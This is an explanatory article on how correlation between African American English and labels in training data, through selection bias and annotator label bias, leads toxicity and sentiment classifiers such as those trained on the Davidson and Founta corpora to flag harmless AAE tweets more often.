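# How correlation between dialect and label in training data biases sentiment and toxicity classifiers

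## What does it mean for dialect and label to be correlated in training data?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories. A sentiment classifier sorts texts into positive and negative, and researchers and companies use it to gauge opinion across more posts than anyone could read. A toxicity classifier picks out abusive or hateful texts, usually so that a platform can hide them or send them to a moderator. Discourse, whose forum software can plug into Google's toxicity classifier Perspective, quotes Perspective's definition of a toxic comment: one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of a discussion. (Perspective itself closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.)

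To build a sentiment or toxicity classifier, developers collect thousands of texts, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts numerical weights so that the program's outputs match the labels as often as possible. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used a simple version. They split each tweet into single words and runs of two or three words, kept at most 10,000 of these as features, and fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features of a tweet and converts the sum into a probability. A word that appears mostly in tweets labelled "abusive" gets a weight that raises the predicted probability of "abusive". The procedure has no information about why the word appears in those tweets, so a word that reflects who was writing can get the same weight as a word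 that reflects what the writer meant.

Toxicity labels, the answers a classifier is trained to give, usually come from people who read and judge the texts. Sentiment labels can be assigned automatically. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) labeled tweets by whether they contained emoji from a happy list or a sad list. They discarded tweets with emoji from both lists, then deleted the emoji so that a classifier had to work from the words. The sentiment dataset developed from this method is called Moji. Its labels are noisy. For example, Elazar and Goldberg found a tweet whose writer was both "so angry" and "so happy" with someone, but which was labeled sad because of its emoji.

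### African American English, and how researchers find it on Twitter

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, sounds and vocabulary. It has over 30 million speakers, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). Many but not all African Americans speak it, and some of its speakers are not African American, as *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) points out. Linguists have long agreed that it is not failed standard English. The Linguistic Society of America's *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997) called it "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

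The studies that follow compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE), which some papers call white-aligned English. In AAE, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly, not that he is driving now. "He at home" leaves out the "is" that SAE requires. On Twitter, AAE writers also spell words the way they sound, such as "sumn" for "something" and "talmbout" for "talking about". Words, spellings and constructions that are more common in one dialect than in another are called dialect markers.

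Tweets do not come with a dialect tag, and most Twitter profiles do not give the user's race. Nearly all the work in this area therefore relies on data from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). They started with an archive of 16 billion tweets from 2013 and kept the 90 million whose coordinates fell inside a U.S. census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they then removed retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and users with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

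For each block group, the census gives the percentages of residents who are non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. Blodgett and colleagues averaged these over all the places a user had tweeted from to get four numbers for each user. They then fitted a statistical model in which each of the four categories has its own word frequencies and each tweet is a mixture of the four. They initially assumed that a tweet's mixture resembles its author's census numbers, but the tweet's words can override that assumption. A tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood may be classified as not AAE if its vocabulary is typical of other places, and one person can write AAE in one message and SAE in the next. For each tweet, the model estimates how much of the language belongs to each category.

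Blodgett and colleagues confirmed that their method picks up AAE, and not just where users live, by looking for features that linguists had already described. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely under the African American word frequencies as under the others, and "sumn" was about 521 times as likely. The exception was "brotha", which is now in general use. The "he be driving" construction was about 12 times as frequent in tweets by users with strongly African American-aligned language as in tweets by their white-aligned counterparts.

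This method does not measure race. Blodgett and colleagues call the census numbers "a rough proxy" for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood. People do not all match their neighbours, and dialect does not correspond one to one with race. The size of the AAE group also depends on the thresholds a researcher chooses. Blodgett and colleagues kept users with at least 80 percent African American-aligned language and under 5 percent Hispanic- or Asian-aligned language, which gave 830,000 tweets. Davidson and colleagues allowed up to 10 percent Hispanic- or Asian-aligned language and got 1.1 million.

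The method does much worse away from Twitter. Deas and colleagues ran it over C4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, and asked native speakers to check a sample of the documents it selected. The annotators found AAE features in 44.7 percent of documents with an estimated AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those with a probability of 0.9 or higher. Many of the documents without them were lists of search terms and of artists such as Lil Wayne. Web pages differ greatly from the casual tweets used to build the model, so these figures are weak evidence of its error rate on Twitter. But they do show that the model responds to vocabulary and can misidentify text as AAE because of it.

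The dialect tag on each tweet comes partly from the same words that a sentiment or toxicity classifier takes as input. Elazar and Goldberg, who kept only tweets tagged with a confidence above 80 percent, describe their data as an extreme case for this reason. A network they trained to tell the two groups apart was right 83.9 percent of the time. A difference in how a classifier handles the two groups is therefore evidence about AAE-like writing, but weaker evidence about how the classifier would handle black users as a whole, many of whom write SAE some or all of the time.

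### A two-by-two table

Take 100,000 tweets, each with a sentiment label and a dialect tag, in these numbers:

| | Happy | Sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| SAE | 10,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

This set has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers of AAE and SAE tweets, but dialect and label are still correlated. If they were independent, each of the four combinations of dialect and label would contain 25,000 tweets. Instead, 40,000 of the 50,000 happy tweets are AAE, compared with 10,000 of the 50,000 sad ones. This statistical association between dialect and label within a training set is the group-label correlation. Someone who knew only a tweet's dialect could guess "happy" for every AAE tweet and "sad" for every SAE tweet and be right 80,000 times out of 100,000.

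Researchers usually report the skew as a stereotyping ratio, r, which is the share of one class that is AAE. The shares are reversed in the other class. In the table, r is 40,000/50,000, or 0.8. An r of 0.5 means dialect and label are uncorrelated, and an r of 1 means each label appears with only one dialect. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built training sets with ratios of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They kept the totals at 50,000 for each label and each dialect, so only the pairing of dialect with label changed.

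The ratio converts easily into an ordinary correlation coefficient. For two yes-or-no variables, multiply the two cells on the main diagonal, subtract the product of the other two cells, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. With the numbers above:

(40,000 × 40,000 − 10,000 × 10,000) / (50,000 × 50,000) = 0.6

When each label and each dialect makes up half the set, two of the four cells each hold r/2 of the data and the other two each hold (1 − r)/2. The numerator is then (r² − (1 − r)²)/4 and the denominator is 1/4, so the correlation is 2r − 1. A ratio of 0.6 gives a correlation of 0.2, and a ratio of 0.7 gives 0.4. A ratio below 0.5 gives a negative correlation, which means that AAE is associated with the sad label.

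The shortcut works only when the two classes are the same size. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also tested training sets in which nine tweets in ten were happy. In those sets, a ratio of 0.8 gives a correlation of about 0.41 instead of 0.6, so ratios from sets with different class balances are not directly comparable.

Correlation also differs from under-representation, although people often confuse the two. *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) included one training set that was 70 percent positive, with 18 percent of the tweets in each class coming from the AAE group. A classifier may well handle AAE poorly there because it has few examples to learn from. But the AAE share is the same in both classes, so the correlation is zero and dialect on its own does not help predict the label.

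The term "stereotyping" comes from cases like occupation, but it now covers any data set in which one group is over-represented under one label, even a favorable one, such as happiness for AAE in the table. Subramanian and colleagues explain the term with surgeons, more of whom are men than women; in their set of short biographies, 90 percent of the surgeons were male and 90 percent of the nurses female. Han and colleagues even use "anti-stereotypical" for training sets in which they reversed the original skew, which on Moji means pairing AAE with sadness. The experimenters chose the direction of the skew. Elazar and Goldberg produced their 80:20 splits by sampling, to imitate the skews they expected in real data, so the figure of 0.8 doesn't measure how happy AAE speakers are on Twitter. In toxicity corpora, where nobody set the ratio on purpose, AAE tends to go with the toxic label.

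### Measuring unequal errors

A correlation in the training data matters if it makes a classifier err more often, or in a different direction, on one group's texts. Suppose that someone tests a toxicity classifier on 400 tweets, 100 toxic and 100 harmless in each dialect. The numbers are invented:

| | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 90 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
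| SAE | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 |

The classifier labels 160 of 200 texts correctly in each dialect, an accuracy of 80 percent, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of texts of a given class that the classifier labels correctly. For the toxic class, it is 0.90 in AAE and 0.70 in SAE. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 0.30 in AAE and 0.10 in SAE, so a harmless text is three times as likely to be flagged if it is in AAE.

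The TPR gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates for one class. Ravfogel and colleagues write it as

gap(y) = P(prediction = y | group 1, true label y) − P(prediction = y | group 2, true label y)

For the toxic class, the gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. For the harmless class, it is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, which is the difference in false positive rates with its sign reversed. So in a two-class problem, a paper that reports TPR gaps for both classes has also reported the FPR gap. Many papers combine the gaps into one figure. Han and colleagues square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives 0.20 in this example. They report 1 minus the result as "fairness", so that higher is better.

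*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines the two fairness criteria that underlie these measures. A classifier satisfies equal opportunity if the true positive rate for the favourable outcome, such as getting a loan, is the same in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds if the false positive rate is also the same. The invented classifier fails both criteria, whichever label is considered favourable. For a writer on a moderated platform, the favourable label is presumably "harmless", so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

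Both criteria compare texts that have the same true label, which matters when the data are skewed. A perfect classifier run on the 100,000 tweets above would label 80 percent of the AAE tweets and 20 percent of the SAE tweets as happy. It would fail demographic parity, an older criterion that requires equal shares of each prediction in both groups. Hardt and colleagues consider this a defect of demographic parity. The same classifier would pass equalized odds because it makes no errors in either group.

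Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are limited because they are "oblivious", meaning that they use only the predictions, the true labels and the groups. The same gap of 0.20 could therefore come from a skewed pairing of dialect and label, too few AAE examples, or incorrect labels. To tell these causes apart, a researcher has to change the training data and measure the gap again, as the Moji experiments do by varying the stereotyping ratio.

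## Where does the correlation in real toxicity data come from?

In toxicity data, unlike in Moji, researchers have to measure how strongly dialect correlates with the label. Sap, Card and colleagues did this in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) for two widely used sets of labelled tweets, the Davidson corpus (about 25,000 tweets) and the Founta corpus (about 100,000). They used Blodgett and colleagues' model to estimate the probability that each tweet is AAE, then calculated the correlation between that probability and each label.

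| Corpus | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Founta | Normal | 53,851 | −0.307 |

The two highest figures are close to the correlation in a balanced set with a stereotyping ratio of 0.7. The comparison is only rough, because the classes in the real data differ in size and Sap and colleagues used a probability of dialect instead of a yes-or-no tag.

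The "hate speech" label in the Davidson corpus has almost no correlation with AAE, probably because of how the corpus's creators designed the labels. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) separated "offensive" from "hate speech" partly because some African Americans use the n-word, spelled with a final "a", in everyday conversation. Annotators could therefore call such a tweet offensive without calling it hateful. They more often applied "hate speech" to tweets with the "-er" spelling or with homophobic slurs.

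The correlation of 0.141 for "hateful" in the Founta corpus depends mostly on the "-a" spelling. When Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing it, the correlation fell to 0.047. No other correlation depended so much on one word. The correlation for "abusive" fell only slightly without tweets containing "ass" or "bitch". It rose without tweets containing "fucking", which is common in abusive tweets but not typical of AAE.

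### How researchers built the two corpora

Thomas Davidson, who later led the 2019 study of racial bias in five datasets, built the 2017 corpus with different coauthors. They started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users consider hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. They then drew a random sample of about 25,000 from the tweets that contained at least one Hatebase term.

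At least three crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither, and each tweet received the majority label. Davidson and colleagues told the workers to consider the context and warned that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. About three quarters of the tweets were labelled offensive but not hate speech.

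In *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) relied less on word lists. They collected 32 million tweets from Twitter's public stream over 11 days in spring 2017 and removed spam, retweets and non-English tweets. They combined about 70,000 random tweets with 10,000 "boosted" ones. Each boosted tweet had to contain a word from one of two lists of offensive terms and get a strongly negative rating from a sentiment program. Five crowdworkers labelled each tweet as abusive, hateful, spam or normal. When they compared 10,000 tweets from each group, almost half of all the labels were "abusive" or "hateful", and nearly all of these were on boosted tweets.

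The corpus that other researchers use is larger than the 80,000 tweets in the original paper, and probably has a higher share of boosted tweets. About 32 percent of its tweets are labelled abusive or hateful, while these labels made up less than 20 percent of the original judgements. Founta and colleagues had said they planned to add more boosted tweets.

### Selection bias

Selection bias is a correlation created by the choice of which texts to collect. Some papers, including *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), call it sampling bias. Selection bias is hard to avoid because abuse is rare. Founta and colleagues estimate that each type of abuse makes up between 0.1 and 3 percent of tweets, so 25,000 random tweets would contain at most about 750 examples of any one type. Developers therefore look for tweets with words that often appear in abuse.

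Those words appear at different rates in AAE and SAE. Davidson and colleagues (2019) counted two of them in 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly write AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly write SAE. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in about 2.25 percent of the AAE users' tweets and 0.15 percent of the SAE users' tweets. For "bitch", the figures were 1.7 and 0.5 percent.

AAE users wrote 7 percent of these 15.6 million tweets. But a search for the n-word spelling would return about 24,750 tweets from AAE users and 21,750 from SAE users, which makes the AAE users' share 53 percent. In a search for "bitch", their share would be about 21 percent. Davidson and colleagues say that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 corpus because people use the Hatebase terms associated with AAE more often than many of the other terms.

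A high share of AAE is not yet a correlation between AAE and a label. That also depends on which tweets the search leaves out and how annotators label the rest. Suppose that there are 1,000 tweets in each dialect, that the same number in each are abusive, and that every abusive tweet contains a word on the search list. The numbers are invented:

| | Abusive | Harmless swearing | Harmless, other listed word | No listed word |
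|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 10 | 40 | 20 | 930 |
| SAE | 10 | 5 | 20 | 965 |

The search returns 70 AAE tweets and 35 SAE tweets. If annotators label all swearing as offensive, 50 of the 70 AAE tweets (71 percent) get that label, compared with 15 of the 35 SAE tweets (43 percent), and the correlation between AAE and "offensive" is 0.28. If they labelled all 2,000 tweets by the same rule, the correlation would be only 0.10, because most tweets in both dialects contain no swearing. The search strengthens the correlation by discarding 930 harmless AAE tweets.

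If the annotators instead label only the abusive tweets as offensive, they label 10 of the 70 AAE tweets and 10 of the 35 SAE tweets that way. The correlation is then −0.17, so AAE is associated with the harmless label. In this example, searching for swear words links AAE to toxicity only if the annotators also treat harmless swearing as toxic. The two sources of bias are therefore hard to separate in a finished corpus.

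Many of the harmless tweets in the Davidson corpus got in by accident. Hatebase includes words with ordinary meanings, such as "charlie", "bird" and "yankees", and tweets that use them in those senses make up part of the "neither" class. These words are not especially common in AAE. Everyday AAE tweets with no Hatebase term could not enter the sample, so the corpus has few examples of AAE with a harmless label. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), which compares three abuse datasets, supports this account. It concludes that text search lowers the share of offensive posts that are abusive.

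The random tweets in the Founta corpus should weaken the correlation, because they bring in everyday AAE. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" in the Founta corpus is lower than that between AAE and "offensive" in the Davidson corpus, but only by 0.065. This difference may not be due to the search method alone, since the two corpora also differ in their labels, annotators and proportion of toxic tweets.

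Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, looked at which tweets produce the correlation in the Founta corpus. They removed spam and duplicates, merged the "abusive" and "hateful" labels, and used a statistical model to sort the vocabulary of the remaining 75,023 tweets into 30 topics. Most topics had little or no connection with AAE. The main exception was a topic of everyday cursing, with words such as "ass" and "bitch". In abusive tweets with an 80 percent probability of being AAE, this topic accounted for more than half of the expected content.

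Davidson and Bhattacharya doubted that the typical tweets in this topic were meant as abuse. One writer, for example, complained about "ole dusty" Mississippi but was glad to be there for the moment. Another topic, which included personal attacks, threats and pornography, made up less of the content of abusive tweets as the probability of AAE rose. This suggests that much of the correlation comes from everyday swearing. But Davidson and Bhattacharya warn that the dialect model may respond to the same words as the annotators, which would exaggerate the correlation.

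### Label bias

Label bias is a correlation caused by annotators labelling similar texts differently depending on dialect. Annotators can do this without being hostile to AAE speakers. For example, an annotator who doesn't know that "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday" in AAE may take it as an insult. Marking every swear word as offensive, whatever the dialect, also produces more mistakes in AAE if a larger share of its swearing is harmless.

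The label definitions can contribute to the correlation between dialect and label. Founta and colleagues defined abusive language as strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity, and included language that shows "intense emotion". A tweet could meet this definition without attacking anyone. *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (Harris, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out that "offensive" in the Davidson corpus covers any text with profanity, whether or not it does harm. Some of the correlation may therefore come from annotators following the definitions correctly.

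The annotators of the Founta corpus may also not have known AAE well enough to recognise when it was harmless. They came from 114 countries, with 48 percent from Venezuela and only 9.8 percent from the United States. In 2019, Davidson and colleagues criticised the lack of any check on whether the annotators' backgrounds affected the labels, or whether they understood English well enough for the task.

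Sap and colleagues tested for label bias by giving 1,351 tweets from the two corpora to three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The tweets covered both dialects and the different toxicity labels. The control group saw only the tweets. The dialect group also saw each tweet's estimated dialect, and the race group also saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. Each group gave five ratings per tweet. The workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

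The mean rating of AAE tweets as offensive to anyone was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 in each of the other groups (with "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1). The share of "yes" answers was 42.5 percent in the control group and 33.1 percent in the dialect group. Ratings of personal offence differed less, with a mean of 0.33 in the control group and 0.25 in the race group. The difference between the control and dialect groups was smaller still and not statistically significant.

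All three groups rated the same tweets, so the tweets' content cannot explain the difference. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) conclude in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that part of the problem lies in annotation rather than in the text. But the workers who saw the dialect or race also read that certain words, including the "-a" spelling of the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the dialect or race information and this advice.

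About 75 percent of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have given milder ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The paper gives the group means only for AAE tweets, so the extra instructions may also have made workers more lenient towards SAE. The drop of 0.11 does not measure how much of the correlation in the corpora comes from label bias, because Sap and colleagues did not recalculate the correlation with the new ratings.

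### Which annotators rate AAE as toxic?

If label bias comes from unfamiliarity or prejudice, some annotators should show more of it than others. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) tested this in two studies of U.S. crowdworkers. The annotators rated how offensive and how racist they found each post, and answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a set that measured racist beliefs such as denying that racial inequality exists.

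In the larger study, 641 people rated 15 posts, five of which were in AAE without vulgar words. People with more racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was 0.089, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the ratings. No belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and white annotators did not differ significantly.

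The other study had 173 annotators and 571 posts, including 270 AAE posts from the Founta corpus, some of them vulgar. More conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated AAE posts as more offensive. The standardised effects were again small, at about 0.14 each, and the effect of racist beliefs was not quite statistically significant. Conservative annotators differed most from the others on posts with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which they were more likely to rate as racist.

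These weak effects do not rule out a large label bias. Sap and colleagues compared annotators with one another, so they could not detect a mistake that nearly all annotators share. If every annotator took "his ass" as an insult, the labels would be biased, but the annotators' beliefs would not predict who made the mistake. An annotator's race also does not show whether that person speaks AAE.

Recent work has recruited annotators who speak African American English (AAE). In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 12 people label the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many AAE features. Three annotators were African American AAE speakers, and the other nine did not speak AAE. The non-speakers' labels depended more on two features involving profanity: the n-word, and uses of "ass" as a pronoun or for emphasis. Non-speakers also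 saw more disgust in the tweets with many AAE features.

This fits the idea that people who don't know AAE react to its swear words. But the AAE speakers reported more of every other emotion, including anger, so they did not simply see the tweets as milder. The study had only three AAE speakers, four of the 12 annotators were authors of the paper, and it measured emotion rather than toxicity.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) studies toxicity, but it groups posts by the people they target, not by dialect. Annotators outside the targeted group rated content about Black people as more toxic than insiders did, and content about Asians as less toxic, so outsiders do not always overestimate harm. A study of toxicity labels in AAE would need annotators who speak AAE and posts in both dialects.

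### Could AAE tweets be toxic more often?

Selection bias and label bias might not explain the whole correlation. If a larger share of AAE tweets were toxic, dialect and toxicity would be correlated even in a random sample with perfect labels. Sap and colleagues assume in a footnote that the average tweet is not "inherently more toxic in a particular dialect". They add that testing this would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity and toxic speech.

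Davidson and colleagues assumed in 2019 that if rates of racist abuse differed, white people would use more of it than African Americans, since white people often target African Americans with it. They had no reason to expect a difference in sexism. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out different rates of toxic language as an explanation for their results.

The counts of the n-word spelling and "bitch" show that the groups use particular swear words at different rates. Whether this makes AAE more toxic depends on the definition of toxicity. If any profanity counts as offensive, this difference alone produces a correlation. If toxic means likely to drive people out of a discussion, as in Perspective's definition, word counts alone don't establish a correlation, because the same word can be an insult in one conversation and a friendly greeting in another.

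Two kinds of evidence weaken the objection but don't settle it. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contain the same swear word, most of the differences in how classifiers treated the two groups persisted but were generally smaller. The tweets could still have differed in other ways. Sap and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because all the groups of annotators rated the same tweets. It is evidence of label bias whatever the true rates of toxicity are, but it does not show that those rates are equal.

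Another way to hold content fixed is to write each message in both dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) does this with 20 pairs of messages and 15 pairs of self-introductions, using 19 language models as annotators. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so content cannot explain a difference in their labels. But researchers wrote these texts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often real AAE and SAE speakers write toxic messages.

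To compare the true rates, researchers would need random tweets from both groups, collected without searching for swear words. They would need annotators who understand the dialect, can see the surrounding conversation and judge harm separately from profanity. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* separates harm from profanity by asking annotators whether a tweet contains words that may look toxic even if its meaning is not. Researchers would also need the writers' own reports of their race or dialect, instead of a dialect tag inferred from the tweets.

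The sample would have to be large because abuse is rare. If 1 percent of tweets in each group were abusive, 10,000 tweets per group would be enough to estimate the difference to within about 0.3 percentage points. Neither of the 2019 papers includes such a sample, so equal rates of toxicity remain an assumption.

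## How differently do classifiers trained on these data treat African American English?

Sap and colleagues trained one neural network on the Davidson corpus and another on the Founta corpus to see whether classifiers learn the correlation between AAE and toxic labels. They held back 15 percent of each corpus, ran the networks on those tweets, and counted how often each network's label differed from the annotators' label.

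### Errors on the corpora's own tweets

| Training corpus | Label wrongly chosen | AAE tweets (%) | White-aligned tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3 | 9.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Davidson | Neither | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Founta | Normal | 4.2 | 30.5 |

Each figure is a false positive rate for a single label. The first row covers tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive". The network classified 46.3 percent of those in AAE as offensive, but only 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. For "abusive" in the Founta corpus, the rate was nearly six times as high for AAE as for white-aligned English.

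Besides flagging harmless AAE tweets more often than harmless white-aligned ones, the networks more often missed toxic tweets that were white-aligned. The Founta network labelled as "normal" (which Sap and colleagues call "none") 30.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2 percent of such AAE tweets. Some of the 30.5 percent may be spam, which is hard to tell from ordinary tweets. The Davidson corpus has no spam label, and the network trained on it missed 7.9 percent of the toxic white-aligned tweets and 1.1 percent of the toxic AAE tweets.

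Accuracy figures do not show this difference. The Founta network correctly classified 81.4 percent of AAE tweets and 82.7 percent of white-aligned tweets. The Davidson network was more accurate on AAE tweets, at 94.3 percent against 87.5 percent for white-aligned tweets, because the annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that corpus offensive and the network usually predicted the same label.

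The accuracy figure also limits how many tweets the 46.3 percent can be based on. The Davidson network misclassified 5.7 percent of AAE tweets, so it wrongly called at most 5.7 percent of them offensive. If those errors were 46.3 percent of the AAE tweets without the "offensive" label, then tweets without that label made up at most about 12 percent of the AAE tweets (5.7 divided by 0.463). The whole test set had about 3,700 tweets, so the rate is based on fewer than 460 tweets, and probably far fewer. Some of these were hate speech, so the rate is not exactly the share of harmless AAE tweets that the network flagged.

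The true share of harmless AAE tweets wrongly flagged may well be higher. Sap and colleagues tested the networks against labels from the same annotators who had labelled the training data. If an annotator took a friendly AAE tweet for an insult and the network did the same, the test counted the network as correct instead of recording a false positive.

### Tweets from outside the corpora

Sap and colleagues also ran the networks on two large collections of tweets that were not selected for abusive language. One was Blodgett and colleagues' collection, with dialect estimated from the words. The other had 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race in a survey, including 3,184 who were white and 374 who were African American. Neither collection has toxicity labels, so Sap and colleagues could not count errors and instead averaged the probability that each network gave to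 each label.

| Training corpus and label | AAE tweets (%) | White-aligned tweets (%) | African American authors (%) | White authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 7.4 |

The ratio is a little over 2 when the groups are dialects and about 1.5 when they are races. A smaller ratio for race would be expected if the networks respond to dialect, since race and dialect only partly overlap. The survey tweets also avoid an objection to the dialect comparison, that the model used to group the tweets reads the same words as the classifier. But both comparisons show bias only if the groups are equally toxic on average.

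Davidson and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 with more corpora and a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on single words and short phrases. They expected any bias to come from the training data rather than the type of classifier. They also avoided word representations trained on other text, which might have added their own biases.

They trained one classifier on each of five corpora. Two were the Davidson and Founta corpora. The others were 16,849 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled for racism and sexism, 6,909 tweets that feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled for Waseem, and Golbeck and colleagues' set of 20,360 tweets, each labelled as harassment or not.

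They then drew 1,000 random tweets by users who mostly write AAE and 1,000 by users who mostly write SAE, and recorded what share of each sample a classifier assigned to each label. They repeated this 1,000 times, a procedure called bootstrapping, and averaged the shares. With a million draws from each group, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so the size of the ratios is more informative than the significance tests.

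| Corpus | Label | AAE users' tweets (%) | SAE users' tweets (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Waseem | Racism and sexism | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
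| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

(Davidson and colleagues calculated the ratios before rounding the shares.)

Almost every ratio is above 1. The only ratio below 1 is for racism in the Waseem and Hovy corpus, where most of the racist tweets are anti-Muslim and the classifier rarely used the label. Using activists' labels did not solve the problem, since the classifier trained on them labeled AAE users' tweets as sexist twice as often.

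The word-counting classifier and Sap and colleagues' neural network gave similar results on the Davidson corpus, with ratios of 2.7 and 2.1 for "offensive". This supports Davidson and colleagues' view that the bias comes from the data. Sap and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, their choice of classifier did not affect their findings.

The correlations in the corpora do not fully predict these ratios. "Offensive" has both the highest correlation with AAE and the highest ratio, but "hate speech" in the same corpus has a slightly negative correlation with AAE, and the classifier applied it 2.6 times as often for AAE users.

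This is probably because every tweet in the corpus contains a Hatebase term, so the correlation mainly compares hate speech with other tweets that use offensive words. In ordinary tweets, AAE users write some of those words far more often. The classifier was also poor at recognising hate speech. Annotators had given that label to only 32 percent of the test tweets it classified as hate speech. The ratio for "spam" is harder to explain, since spam also has a negative correlation with AAE.

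### Dialect or particular words?

A classifier could produce all of these differences by reacting to a few swear words, in which case it would penalise AAE users only when they swear. Davidson and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by comparing only tweets that contained the same word. They used "bitch" and the "-a" spelling of the n-word, and drew 100 tweets at a time.

| Word in the tweet | Corpus | Label | AAE users' tweets (%) | SAE users' tweets (%) |
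|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word, "-a" spelling | Davidson | Hate speech | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| n-word, "-a" spelling | Davidson | Offensive | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| n-word, "-a" spelling | Founta | Hateful | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| n-word, "-a" spelling | Founta | Abusive | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| "bitch" | Davidson | Offensive | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| "bitch" | Founta | Hateful | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| "bitch" | Founta | Abusive | 92.5 | 96.8 |

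Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist. For these two corpora, however, the rows for each word add up to nearly 100 percent in both groups, meaning that almost every tweet with one of these words got a toxic label. The groups still differed in which toxic label their tweets got, and for the n-word spelling, SAE users got the harsher one slightly more often. If a classifier flags every tweet containing a word, dialect cannot change whether those tweets are flagged, so the experiment shows little about how these two classifiers treat the rest of a tweet.

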